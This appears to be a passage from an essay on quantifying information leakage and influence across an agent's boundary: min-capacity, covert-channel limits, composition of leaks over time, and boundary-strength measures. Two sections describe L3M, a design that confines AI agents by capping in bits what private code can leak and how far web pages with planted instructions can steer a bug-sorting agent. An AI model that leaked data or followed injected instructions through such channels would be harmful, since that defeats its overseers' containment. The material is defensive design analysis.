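Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, apply this to a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program picks a user at random and prints the user's name and password.

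| What the spy wants | Chance before | Chance after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole database | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ | 10 bits |
| One particular user's password | about 0.001 | about 0.002 | 1.016 bits |
| Any user's password | about 0.001 | 1 | 10 bits |

The same program produces all these leaks, so how separate the database is depends on who is looking. The table also shows a weakness of measuring leakage as a ratio. The spy who wants the whole database gains almost nothing and the spy who wants any password gets one for certain, but both leaks are 10 bits.

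Alvim and colleagues therefore also study *additive* leakage, which is the difference between the chances instead of the logarithm of their ratio. It has the opposite weakness, because a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 and a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 both count as 0.3, although the second seems much more significant. They suggest, as a rough rule, that a leak is significant only if it is large by both measures.

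Another of Smith's programs shows that g-leakage can rank two leaks in either order. The program always reveals all but the last three bits of the agent's 64-bit state, so eight candidates remain. Its min-entropy leakage is 61 bits, almost exactly the same as the all-or-nothing leak's. But an outsider who gets three guesses finds the state 37.5% of the time with this program, and only about 12.5% of the time with the all-or-nothing leak.

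If a wrong guess is worse than no guess, the order reverses. Suppose the outsider gains 1 for a right guess, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for not guessing. With three digits hidden, any guess is probably wrong, so the outsider does best not to guess, and the leak adds nothing to the expected gain. The all-or-nothing leak raises the expected gain from 0.5 to 0.5625, because the outsider knows when the answer is certain and guesses only then.

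Alvim and colleagues show that mutual information fits the same scheme, as the additive leakage for an observer who assigns a probability to every possible state and gains the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true one. Someone predicting an agent's next move does much the same thing. This is why infiltration equals the error of the best decision rule that ignores the outside, and why mutual information is better suited to measuring separateness than secrecy.

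### Capacities, and a limit for every observer

A definition of separateness shouldn't have to list everyone who might be watching and what they want. A single limit on leakage that covers all of them would help.

Capacities go part of the way by removing the prior. Just as channel capacity is the largest mutual information under any prior, *min-capacity* is the largest min-entropy leakage under any prior. Min-capacity is easy to calculate from the channel's table, because the worst prior is always the one that makes every state equally likely. For each observation, take the largest entry in its column, add these entries up and take the logarithm:

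min-capacity = log₂ Σ (the largest entry in column y), summed over all observations y.

In the table for the 55% detector, the largest entry in each column is 0.55, so the sum is 1.1, which gives 0.14 bits. For the cancer test, the sum is 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83, which gives 0.87 bits. The test no longer counts as harmless, because min-capacity allows for another group of patients having a much higher rate of cancer.

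| | Channel capacity | Min-capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 55% detector | 0.0072 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Parity program | 0.19 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Cancer test | 0.58 bits | 0.87 bits |
| Password check | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All-or-nothing leak | 61 bits | 61 bits |

The two capacities are equal for any program that doesn't use chance. Otherwise channel capacity can be lower, but it is never higher.

Min-capacity also bounds leakage to every observer. For every prior and every gain function, g-leakage is at most the min-capacity, provided that gains are never negative and the number of possible guesses is finite. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues call this the "Miracle" theorem.

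The proof starts from the fact that, whatever the true state is, observation y appears with a probability no larger than the largest entry in y's column. So the expected gain from the cases where y appears is at most that entry times the expected gain from making the same guess without any observation. That gain is no larger than the best expected gain available beforehand. Summing over all observations shows that the best expected gain can grow at most by a factor equal to the sum of the column maxima. The bound for each observation can fail if some gains are negative.

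Under these conditions, the 55% detector can't raise any observer's expected gain by more than 10%, whatever the observer wants. For example, suppose a gambler bets their only coin at even odds on the agent's bit. The detector raises the expected number of coins they hold after the bet from 1 to 1.1, which is an increase of exactly 10%. The limit doesn't apply to the gambler's net winnings, because those can be negative. Their expected value rises from 0 to 0.1 coins, which is an infinite relative increase.

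Min-capacity even covers facts that don't seem to involve the agent. Alvim and colleagues repeat an example from the privacy researcher Cynthia Dwork, about someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. This person could work out Turing's height from statistics about Lithuanian women, though the statistics contain nothing about him. Ibrahim Issa, Aaron Wagner and Sudeep Kamath use the name *maximal leakage* for the largest min-entropy leakage about anything related to the hidden state in this way. Mestel, who calls it Dalenius leakage, proves that it equals the min-capacity of the channel once we delete the rows for states with zero probability. Maximal leakage therefore depends on which states are possible but not on how likely they are, which removes much of the objection that a leakage figure depends on the chosen distribution.

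Limiting min-capacity also bounds the chance of rare disasters more tightly than limiting mutual information does. Dividing each column's largest entry by the sum of these largest entries gives probabilities that don't depend on the hidden state, so they describe a sealed system. No event can be more than 2^C times as likely in the real system as in this sealed one, where C is the min-capacity. If C is 0.0001 bits, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance in the sealed system has a chance of at most 1.00007 in a million in the real one. With the same limit on mutual information, the best guarantee was about 29 in a million, although the two calculations use slightly different sealed systems.

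### Counting the possible messages

No entry in a channel's table is larger than 1, so each column adds at most 1 to the sum, and the min-capacity is at most the logarithm of the number of columns. A designer who makes sure that only N different messages can get out therefore limits the leak to log₂ N bits for every prior and every observer that the theorem covers, without needing to know any probabilities. Lampson's suggestion of restricting the format of a bill works this way.

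Doychev and Köpf (2016) bound what a program leaks through its use of memory by counting the different patterns an observer could see while it runs. They do this for stronger observers, who can follow every access to the instruction cache, and for weaker ones, who see only which page or block of memory the program is using. Mestel extends the idea to observers who choose their own inputs. If the system is deterministic, the capacity is the logarithm of the largest number of different outputs that any one strategy for choosing inputs could produce.

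*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a design for running AI agents, applies the same kind of limit to a whole agent. It describes a project that has private source code and needs research from the internet. A private agent can read the code but has no network access, so it mails questions to a researcher agent, which can use the network but can't read the code. The researcher searches the web and mails back a summary.

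Write S for the source code, M for everything the private agent mails out, E for everything the researcher sends to the internet and Z for public information. If the researcher learns about the code only from the mail, and the mail always has a fixed length of k bytes, then

I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

The first step holds because the researcher composes everything it sends from the mail and public information, and rewriting a message can't add information about the code. The last step holds because k bytes can take only 2^(8k) different values. If k is 100, at most 800 bits about the code can leave, even if the researcher sends gigabytes. This is far too little for most source files but enough for three 256-bit encryption keys.

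This design combines a sealed boundary with a limit on what may pass through it. A Markov blanket alone would let the private agent mail out the entire code. The mail is the permitted route, and the calculation assumes that no information about the code gets out any other way. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is demanding, because the timing and number of letters and any shared files must either count as part of M or be ruled out. L3M's access rules express the split between the agents but don't prove that these other routes are closed, and the software doesn't yet enforce a limit in bits.

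Eisenach and colleagues also propose, but haven't built, a tighter version in which the researcher sends back a list of N options and the private agent replies only with the number of its choice. A choice among 256 options reveals at most 8 bits, however much private data went into it. This works only if the researcher understands the options without help from the private side.

Counting is too crude for most physical leaks. It never gives a limit between 0 and 1 bit, because a channel with two possible messages already gets a limit of 1 bit. The 55% detector has two readings, so its limit by counting is about seven times its min-capacity. A boundary made of skin or metal has many possible readings, nearly all noise, so the limit would be too high to be useful.

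### Influence on the agent

Secrecy is about what gets out, but an agent is also less separate if the outside can change it directly. In *Quantification of Integrity* (2010), Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call the inward counterpart of leakage *contamination*, meaning the amount of information from untrusted inputs that reaches a program's trusted outputs. They define it as the mutual information between those inputs and outputs, given the trusted inputs, which is the same form as Critch's infiltration.

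Min-entropy leakage, unlike mutual information, can differ between the two directions. In the password check, seeing the answer raises the chance of guessing the password from 1/4 to 1/2, which is 1 bit. Seeing the password raises the chance of guessing the answer from 3/4 to 1, which is only 0.42 bits. Anyone using a guessing measure for inward influence therefore has to decide who is guessing what. An animal's separateness depends on how much a magnetic field affects its next move, and seems to have little to do with how well someone could work out the field's direction by examining its nerves.

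Min-capacity suits this purpose better than the one-guess measure because it also limits how well someone could steer the agent. Suppose a manipulator controls the outside and must bring about one of the agent's N possible next states, chosen uniformly at random. Without influence, the manipulator succeeds 1/N of the time on average. With influence, the manipulator does best by choosing the outside state that makes the target most likely, and the probability of success is then the largest entry in the target's column. The average success rate is therefore the sum of the column maxima divided by N. Influence thus multiplies the manipulator's chances by the sum of the column maxima, which is the same sum that defines min-capacity.

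Someone who controlled the magnetic field that slightly affects the animal's turns could get the turn they wanted 55% of the time instead of 50%. That is a factor of 1.1, or 0.14 bits.

L3M also includes a design for this direction. An agent that sorts bug reports needs to use web pages that anyone can edit, and a page may contain planted instructions. So a separate AI agent with no access to anything else reads the page and answers a fixed question, such as whether the page reports a fault in a certain part of the software. A program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" and passes on that word. If the timing and failures of the call reveal nothing else, the page can influence the sorting agent by at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, per call.

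A hostile page can still choose which of the three words gets through. Eisenach and colleagues note that the limit bounds how far the page can steer the answer but doesn't ensure that the answer is right. Clarkson and Schneider likewise use a separate measure, suppression, for how much information about the correct output is lost.

### Which agents count as separate

The choice of leakage measure can reverse the verdict on whether an agent is separate. In the first two rows below, the leak comes from inside an agent. The medical test can stand for a detector of a rare internal state, and the PIN for an internal code that an outsider gets a single chance to guess.

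| Leak | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage | Min-capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% detector | 0.0072 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Complete 64-bit state, one time in 10,000 | 0.0064 bits | 50.7 bits | 50.7 bits |
| Cancer test | 0.023 bits | 0 bits | 0.87 bits |
| One guess at a random four-digit PIN | 0.0015 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

At a limit of 0.01 bits, every boundary in the table except the one with the cancer test qualifies by mutual information, only the one with the cancer test qualifies by min-entropy leakage, and none qualifies by min-capacity. At a limit of 1 bit, all four qualify by mutual information, and all except the rare complete leak qualify by the other two measures.

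Min-entropy leakage under a single prior is the weakest candidate for defining separateness, since it can be zero even when an observer learns something useful. Mutual information is the natural choice if separateness means that one can predict an agent well without looking outside it, because it measures exactly how much worse the prediction gets from ignoring the outside. It also gives the rare complete leak a slightly lower value than the 55% detector. That is reasonable for predicting an ordinary step but unacceptable for guarding a secret, especially if the agent's state stays the same and the outsider can keep looking.

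Min-capacity gives the strongest guarantee. Each present state of the agent's inside and boundary has its own table, with a row for each state of the outside and a column for each possible next state of the agent. The limit applies to the largest min-capacity among these tables. The outward flow is limited in the same way. Because min-capacity is never lower than mutual information, any boundary that passes is also a boundary at level ε in the original sense. A boundary at level ε may still not pass, as the rare complete leak shows.

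But this strictness brings back the problem with noninterference. Suppose a burst of radiation could pass through an agent's sense organs and destroy it within one step. The agent's destruction is almost certain in the row for that outside state, and its survival is almost certain in an ordinary row. The column maxima therefore add up to at least about 2, and the min-capacity is at least about 1 bit, however rare such bursts are. With a limit below 1 bit, an agent would not count as separate if a sudden outside event could destroy it in this way, which rules out every living thing. By contrast, a burst with a one-in-a-trillion chance at each step adds only about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits of mutual information.

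Elga treats rocks as isolated only under certain background conditions, and the same approach works here. Anyone who limits min-capacity should state the range of outside conditions that the limit covers, such as ordinary weather and ordinary radiation, and calculate the table using only the rows for those conditions. The guarantee then holds for every condition in that range, however unlikely, but not for conditions outside it, so the probability of leaving the range needs a separate limit.

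## Leakage that adds up over time

A limit on leakage at each step doesn't limit what an outsider can learn by looking more than once. Suppose the detector that is right 55% of the time keeps reading the same unchanging bit, with fresh noise each time, and the outsider guesses the value that most of the readings show. This guess is correct about 84% of the time after 100 readings and over 99.9% of the time after 1,000. No reading carries more than 0.0072 bits, so the boundary stays within a limit of 0.01 bits at every step.

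If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at every step to choose a new bit, old readings don't help the outsider guess the current one. The outsider's chance of guessing correctly stays at 55%, no matter how many steps pass.

Most internal states fall between these two cases. Suppose the bit flips with a fixed probability at each step, and the outsider combines all the readings so far optimally, which means giving older readings less weight.

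| Average time between flips | Chance of guessing the present bit |
|---|---|
| 2 steps (the same as a new coin toss every step) | 55% |
| 10 steps | about 57% |
| 100 steps | about 68% |
| 1,000 steps | about 87% |
| 10,000 steps | about 97% |

The same detector is used in every row, and it needs about 270 readings to identify a fixed bit with 95% confidence. A bit that lasts for thousands of steps therefore has little protection, while one that lasts for ten steps has a lot. So an agent's separateness depends on how fast its internal state changes compared with how fast it leaks.

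Most research on leaks assumes that the secret stays the same. Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues object in *Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets* that real secrets change, as when people replace passwords, military convoys move, and phones travel with their owners. Changing a secret protects it less if an outsider can learn the pattern, such as adding 1 to the end of a password every month. Their proposed measure therefore covers leakage about how secrets change as well as about the secrets themselves. They also find that observers learn more when they can adapt their behaviour to what they have already seen.

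Influence on the agent can also build up. The animal whose nerves respond to a magnetic field turns left 55% of the time when the field points north. If the field stays that way for 100 turns, the animal makes on average 10 more left turns than right turns, which is about the difference that chance alone typically produces. Over 10,000 turns, the average excess is 1,000, or ten times what chance typically produces. But if the animal can see which way it is heading and corrects its course, the effect never builds up. Digital circuits remove small disturbances in a similar way.

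### Average, discounted average or maximum

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* leaves open whether to combine the leakage at different times by taking the average, a discounted average or the maximum. As an example, suppose three agents run for 1,000 steps, and the discounted average gives each step 1% less weight than the one before.

| Agent's leakage | Average | Discounted average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
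| 0.01 bits at every step | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 bits at the first step, then nothing | 0.008 | 0.08 | 8 |
| Nothing until 8 bits at the last step | 0.008 | 0.0000035 | 8 |

With a limit of 0.01 bits, all three agents qualify by the average, only the first qualifies by the maximum, and the first and third qualify by the discounted average. The discounted result is hard to defend if the leak contains an encryption key that is still in use. Discounting makes more sense when it gives older leaks less weight, because old information about a changing agent goes out of date.

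Critch also wants a limit on combined leakage to give a limit on the combined error of the decision rule that predicts the agent, or the reverse. Using the average for both works, and so does using the maximum for both. A limit on average leakage can't guarantee good predictions at every step, because an average of 0.01 bits over 1,000 steps allows a single leak of 10 bits.

The average can also make a bit that the outside has learned almost completely look better protected than bits that stay mostly hidden, because Critch's definition of exfiltration counts only what the outside learns beyond what it already knows. If the outside keeps a record of its readings of a fixed bit, each new reading adds less than the one before. The first adds 0.0072 bits, the first 100 add just under half a bit in total, and the total can never exceed 1 bit. After 1,000 steps the outsider is practically certain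 of the bit, but the average exfiltration is about 0.001 bits per step. If the agent chooses a new bit at every step, the average stays at 0.0072 bits, about seven times higher, although the outsider is never more than 55% confident of any bit.

The total is more informative if we compare it with how much there was to learn. Over 1,000 steps, the outsider learns almost all of the 1 bit there is to learn about the fixed bit, but only 7.2 of the 1,000 bits there are to learn about the changing one.

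Accumulated leakage also affects how long we can safely treat a boundary as sealed. The divergence between a real system and its nearest sealed version adds up from step to step. If leaks in both directions and shared chance events contribute 0.0001 bits at each step, then assuming a sealed boundary changes the probability of any event in the next step by at most 0.59 percentage points. Over 10,000 steps the divergence reaches 1 bit, and the probability of an event over the whole period could be wrong by up to 59 points.

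### When separate leaks can be added

Min-entropy leakage measures how much an observation helps someone guess a secret in one try. Whether we can simply add the leakage from each step to get the total depends on how the secrets and the observations are related. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) proves results for several cases.

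The leakages add exactly if the secrets are unrelated and each observation depends only on its own secret. When the 55% detector reads 100 separate coin tosses once each, it leaks 0.14 bits about each toss and about 13.8 bits in total. This makes the outsider roughly 13,800 times more likely to guess the entire sequence, but the chance is still only about 1 in 10²⁶.

Min-capacity is the largest min-entropy leakage under any prior. For repeated observations of the same secret, the combined min-capacity is at most the sum of the separate min-capacities, and it can be much lower. Kawamoto and colleagues give the example of a detector that is right 90% of the time about a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. One reading leaks 0.85 bits, and a second adds nothing. If the two readings agree, the outsider makes the same guess as before, and if they disagree, the outsider has only a 50% chance of guessing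 right. A third reading would help because it would break ties.

No such rule holds for min-entropy leakage under a single prior. Suppose the same detector reads a bit that is 1 nine times out of ten. Even if it reads 0, the bit is just as likely to be 1 as 0, so a single reading never improves on always guessing 1, and its leakage is 0. But after two readings of 0, the bit is nine times as likely to be 0 as 1. With two readings, the outsider's overall chance of guessing correctly rises from 90% to 97.2%, so readings that each leak 0 bits on their own leak 0.11 bits together.

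Kawamoto and colleagues give an upper limit for this case. For each reading after the first, they add the logarithm of the ratio of the most likely secret's probability to the least likely secret's. Here that comes to 3.17 bits, more than three times the information the secret contains.

Slowly changing secrets cause a similar problem. Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and has a 1% chance of flipping between two readings. The limit for the pair is then 6.6 bits above the sum for the separate readings, although there are only two bits to learn. Min-capacity gives a much lower limit. When each reading has its own secret, the min-capacities add up exactly, and the leakage can't exceed their total, however closely the secrets are related. For two readings by the 55% detector, that total is 0.28 bits.

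All of these results assume that the observations are independent once the secrets are fixed. Kawamoto and colleagues give an example that violates this assumption, a program that outputs a random bit and then outputs whether the secret bit differs from it. Either output alone reveals nothing about the secret, but together they reveal it. Something similar can happen with physical leaks if two detectors pick up the same background noise, because an outsider can compare their readings and cancel the noise out.

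Therefore, if the noise is independent across steps, multiplying the per-step limit on min-capacity by the number of steps gives a safe limit on the total leakage. Conditional mutual information adds up correctly even without independent noise, as long as each new observation is conditioned on the complete record of earlier ones. In the random-bit example, the first output adds 0 bits and the second adds 1, for the correct total of 1 bit.

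Kawamoto and colleagues apply their limits to Crowds, a protocol for sending messages anonymously. When users' devices move, routes between them break, and a sender has to run the protocol again. Each run gives an observer another chance to identify the same sender.

### Official limits on covert channels

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense quantified acceptable leakage in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which it used to judge whether computers were secure enough for classified information. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three rates for channels that nobody intended to carry information.

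| Largest possible rate | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | High, and the system should not have such a channel |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to record use of the channel wherever possible |

The highest figure is based on the speed of many computer terminals of the time, about 100 bits per second. It seemed wrong to call a computer secure if secrets could leave it as fast as an ordinary terminal displayed text. Slow channels are tolerated because many of them are built deeply into a system's design, and slowing them below a certain rate also slows the computer for its legitimate users. Recording their use doesn't slow the computer in this way, and it lets administrators notice a serious leak and respond to it.

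None of the three figures depends on how long the leak lasts or how large the secret is. At just under 1 bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in a little over four minutes, and about 10,000 characters of text leak in a day. Even the heat signals in the Ben-Gurion experiment, which were 45 times too slow for the recording requirement, could transmit a key in 32 hours. That matters if the owner changes the key once a year, but much less if it changes every hour.

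In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) calculate how much slowing a leak interferes with ordinary updates in one example database. An update succeeds only if every user who holds a copy of the data agrees. A user with access to secrets can send a message to the person requesting updates by vetoing for 1 and agreeing for 0. The system can disrupt this by making all users veto more often at random, but then ordinary updates fail more often too. The figures below are for 15 users, including the sender and the receiver.

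| Chance that each user vetoes at random | Capacity of the covert channel, per attempt | Average attempts per successful update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 4.9 |
| 30% | 0.005 bits | 211 |

Cutting the leak by a factor of about 200 makes the database about 200 times slower.

### A channel with zero capacity

Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, have a more basic objection to judging a leak by its capacity. Capacity is a long-run rate, so it can be zero even if a short message gets through perfectly.

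Their example is a channel without any noise that carries one bit each time someone uses it. The first use takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and each later use takes twice as long as the one before. After n uses the sender has transmitted n bits in 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the rate is

n / (2ⁿ − 1),

which approaches 0 as n grows. If a tick is one second, the times are:

| Length of message | Time to send it | Average rate, in bits per second |
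|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 second | 1 |
| 4 bits | 15 seconds | 0.27 |
| 10 bits | 17 minutes | 0.0098 |
| 20 bits | 12 days | 0.000019 |
| 30 bits | 34 years | 0.00000003 |

This channel is useless for stealing an encryption key, but it can reveal which of sixteen plans an agent has chosen. That takes only four bits, which the channel sends without error in 15 ticks. Moskowitz and Kang describe another zero-capacity channel, which transmits 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise after that.

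An agent with a fixed internal state has a limited amount of information to leak, so its average leakage always falls towards zero over time, even if an outsider eventually learns the entire state.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. It specifies how much leakage is tolerable in terms of a message's length in bits, the time it takes to get out, and how accurately it arrives. For the fixed bit and the 55% detector, a one-bit message gets out with 55% accuracy in one step, 84% in 100 steps and over 99.9% in 1,000. A designer might accept the first and reject the other two. Moskowitz and Kang don't recommend particular values, and they expect designers to tighten the criterion when secrets are more sensitive.

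They also describe a device called the "pump" that takes short messages into account. It passes data from a less secret system to a more secret one and confirms each delivery to the sender. The timing of the confirmations could carry secrets back, so the pump delays them by random amounts based on how quickly the receiver has recently responded. They report that this makes even a very short message hard to send quickly, without slowing the system when both sides work at about the same speed.

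*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* draws a similar distinction when it classifies secure systems. Some are compromised when a small, fixed amount of information leaks, and others only when information leaks continuously at a high enough rate. A password file is an example of the first kind, and a live video feed of the second. An agent can contain both, since a person has a few lasting secrets and a constant stream of passing thoughts.

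### Nearly decomposable systems

Economists met the same problem of weak links acting over long periods when they studied one part of an economy on its own. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, call a system *nearly decomposable* if the links between its parts are much weaker than the links within them. They show that such a system behaves like a combination of two simpler ones. A set of completely independent parts describes the short run, and a system with just one variable for each part, such as its average, describes the long run.

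For example, suppose a well-insulated building has two rooms, and heat moves between the two halves of each room 100 times as easily as it moves through the wall to the facing half of the other room. Temperature differences halve about every 21 minutes within a room and about every 35 hours between the rooms. One room starts with its halves at 30 and 20 degrees, and the other starts at 15 degrees throughout.

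| Time | Difference within the warm room | Difference between the rooms' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 degrees | 10 degrees |
| 3 hours | 0.02 degrees | 9.4 degrees |
| 10 days | practically 0 | 0.08 degrees |

For the first few hours, we can predict each room fairly well without knowing anything about the other. After several days, the second room has cooled the first by almost 5 degrees, so to predict the first room we also need the second room's average temperature, but still not how heat was distributed within it.

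An agent with weak leaks can be separate in the same two ways. Over a short period, someone can predict it while ignoring everything that bypasses its senses. Over a longer period, they have to include those influences, but perhaps only in summary. For example, to predict how a cold winter affects an animal's energy reserves, it helps to know the average temperature but not the path of every gust of wind.

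Ando and Simon's result describes what happens as the links between parts approach zero, so it doesn't establish how weak the links have to be. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how accurate the approximation is for systems that involve chance. The accuracy depends on the strongest link between the parts and on how tightly each part holds together. If the two halves of a room exchanged heat almost as slowly as the room does with the one next door, its temperature would still be uneven when heat from next door became important, so a single average would not describe it well.

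But weak links don't guarantee short-run independence in every kind of system. Heat flow smooths out small disturbances, whereas collisions between molecules magnify them, as in Elga's example of the Moon rock. A gas may be nearly decomposable when described by its temperature and pressure, but not when described molecule by molecule.

### A limit with a time span

These results suggest replacing the limit on each step with a limit on the total over a stated period. A partition could count as a boundary at level ε over T steps if at most ε bits bypass it in each direction during any T consecutive steps. When T is 1, this is the version of the original definition that uses the maximum. A larger T also limits slow leaks. Of the three agents compared earlier, the one that leaks 0.01 bits at every step qualifies at a level of 1 bit over 100 steps, but not over 1,000.

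Such a definition has to state three things, the first of which is how leakage is measured, including what the leaked information is about. Over 100 steps, the total mutual information is 0.49 bits for the fixed bit and 0.72 bits for the bit that the agent chooses anew each time. The changing bit therefore leaks more about the agent's whole history, but the fixed bit leaks more about its present state, because the outsider guesses the present bit correctly 84% of the time when it is fixed and 55% of the time when it changes.

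The bound must also limit the rate of leakage, because an agent that keeps changing always has something new to reveal. A limit of 10 bits a day allows 3,650 bits over a year.

The count of leakage should start when the state that the limit is meant to protect forms, and continue for at least as long as the agent keeps that state. If the count starts later, an outsider could already have learned a fixed bit completely, and the agent would appear to leak nothing. A bacterium's internal chemistry can change within minutes, while a person may keep a memory for decades, so at the same leakage rate the memory is far more exposed.

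## Where to set the limit and where to draw the line around the agent

Even after we specify the measure and time span for a limit on leakage, we still have to choose how many bits to allow and which variables belong to the agent. A critic can object that any particular number is arbitrary, and that far too many things will count as agents whatever number we pick.

The critic is right that too many things will meet the limit. If the inside contains the whole universe, the outside is empty, so nothing can leak in either direction. If the inside and the boundary are both empty, there is also nothing to leak. A less extreme example is a rock in a vacuum flask, which leaks far less than any animal.

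Scattered collections also qualify. If two rocks on different continents each leak very little, a partition with both inside leaks only about the sum of their leakages. In a museum with 100 well-insulated rocks, there are therefore about 17 trillion ways to choose ten rocks as the inside, all with very low leakage.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, deals with scattered collections by requiring an individual to be connected: however it is split in two, the parts must be able to affect each other within one time step. He works with cellular automata, grids of cells that each update according to the states of nearby cells, so whether two parts can affect each other has an exact answer. In the physical world any two rocks attract each other slightly, so we would also have to choose a minimum strength for a connection. The length of the time step matters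 too. Ants in a colony can't affect each other in a millisecond if they are a metre apart, but they can within a few minutes.

Connectedness doesn't remove the single rock or the universe. Low leakage may be necessary for being a separate agent, but it can't be sufficient.

### A lower limit on exchange

One proposal is that agents exchange information with their surroundings at a rate between two limits. The lower limit would exclude rocks, which are too independent of their surroundings to be interesting, and the upper limit would exclude random noise.

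These limits cover everything that passes between the agent and its surroundings, most of it through the senses and actions, whereas ε limits only what bypasses the senses and actions. A definition could use both. An agent would then be something that takes in and gives out a lot through its senses and actions, and little by any other route.

This works for the rock in the flask but not for a mirror or a telephone cable, which exchange far more information than a hibernating bear. The upper limit is hard to justify, because an animal that evolved sharper eyes would take in more information, and it would be strange if this could stop it from being an agent.

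Rocks and agents differ more clearly in what happens after damage. Splitting a rock with a hammer destroys it, but an injured animal heals. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) lists robustness as a separate requirement. It says that individuals in adaptive systems often have mechanisms that monitor internal states and keep deviations small, and that this helps to distinguish biological phenomena from merely physical ones. Leakage and exchange at a single step do not measure robustness.

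### Leakage as a fraction

The other half of the objection is that the number ε is arbitrary. One way to avoid choosing a number of bits is to measure leakage as a share of something. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, defines the strength of a boundary as

1 − I(inside; outside | boundary) / I(inside; outside).

The fraction compares what the inside and outside still share when we know the boundary with what they share when we don't. The result is 1 for an exact Markov blanket and 0 if knowing the boundary makes no difference. Possati calculates this strength around every point in a space and calls the resulting map the *Markov blanket density*.

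If we define separateness by density, a system can get the worst possible score even when very little information leaks. With the 55% detector, only 0.0072 bits leak, but knowing the boundary doesn't change that amount, so the density is 0.

| Case | Shared given the boundary | Shared in total | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% detector | 0.0072 bits | 0.0072 bits | 0 |
| 99% detector | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits | 0 |
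| Agent that senses a great deal and also leaks | 10 bits | 1,000 bits | 0.99 |
| Perfect isolation | 0 bits | 0 bits | undefined |

The agent in the third row leaks over a thousand times as much as the one with the 55% detector, but it scores almost perfectly because it also learns a lot through its senses. A perfectly isolated system has no score because the formula divides zero by zero.

Possati's algorithm avoids division by zero by adding a millionth to the bottom of the fraction, and it keeps every result between 0.001 and 0.999. With exact measurements in bits, perfect isolation scores 0.999 and the 55% detector scores 0.001. A detector that is right about 50.06% of the time leaks a millionth of a bit and scores 0.5. The score therefore still depends on an arbitrary threshold, now set by the added millionth. In one of his proofs, Possati also adds the small number to the top of the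 fraction, which would give perfect isolation a score of 0. The proof doesn't depend on this case, because it covers only places where the inside and outside share some information.

The density can also fall outside the 0-to-1 range that Possati gives it. For example, if the boundary is a lamp that lights when two unrelated coins match, the fraction is 1 divided by 0.

Possati wants to map how easily an agent can learn about its surroundings in different places. He describes Markov blankets as good modelling tools and doesn't claim that the density is a real property of space. The formula has a problem even for that purpose, because he assumes that an agent can infer nothing where the density is 1, but an agent with perfect eyesight and no leaks would also have a density of 1.

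### Boundaries that leak less than their neighbours

Another way to avoid a fixed leakage limit is to compare a boundary with similar ones. If moving the boundary slightly in any direction increases the leakage, the boundary follows some real feature of the system.

Krakauer and colleagues give a formula for such comparisons. They divide the world into a system and its environment, and define *non-closure* as the information that the environment gives about the system's next state to someone who knows the system's present state:

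nC = I(system next; environment now | system now).

If the system is the agent's inside and actions, and the environment includes its senses, then non-closure is the information that arrives through the senses plus Critch's infiltration. When part of the environment joins the system, non-closure changes in two ways:

new nC = old nC − what the added part was telling the old system + what the remaining environment tells the added part.

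The last term counts only information that the rest of the enlarged system doesn't already supply.

Suppose an animal is asleep with its senses shut off, so all non-closure is leakage. At each step, the left half of its brain receives 5 bits from the right half, and each half receives 0.1 bits from outside the animal.

| System | Calculation | Non-closure per step |
|---|---|---|
| Left half of the brain | 5 + 0.1 | 5.1 bits |
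| Whole brain | 5.1 − 5 + 0.1 | 0.2 bits |
| Brain and a nearby pocket of air | 0.2 − 0.01 + 3 | 3.19 bits |

The pocket of air receives 3 bits from the air around it but influences the brain by only 0.01 bits. Including the pocket therefore makes the system much less closed, as does leaving out half of the brain. We can tell that the line around the whole brain is better than either without choosing a limit.

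The comparison depends on how far we let the line move in one step. Suppose we start from one neuron that receives 1 bit per step, and add a second one that sends it 0.1 bits and receives 2 bits from other neurons. Non-closure rises from 1 bit to 2.9, so a search that adds one neuron at a time stops immediately and never reaches the brain. If the search can move the line any distance, it selects the whole universe, which has no environment and therefore zero non-closure.

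A rock's boundary is also a local optimum, since half a rock exchanges more heat with the other half than the whole rock exchanges with the air. So comparing neighbouring boundaries helps decide where an object ends, but not whether it is an agent.

### How far an agent determines its own future

Low leakage is only the absence of something. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a positive measure of autonomy, which is how much an agent's present state tells us about its next state when we already know the history of its surroundings:

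A = I(agent next; agent now | history of the surroundings).

*Autonomy* (2008), the journal version of the proposal, calls such measures surprisingly rare, given how many fields treat autonomy as a basic concept.

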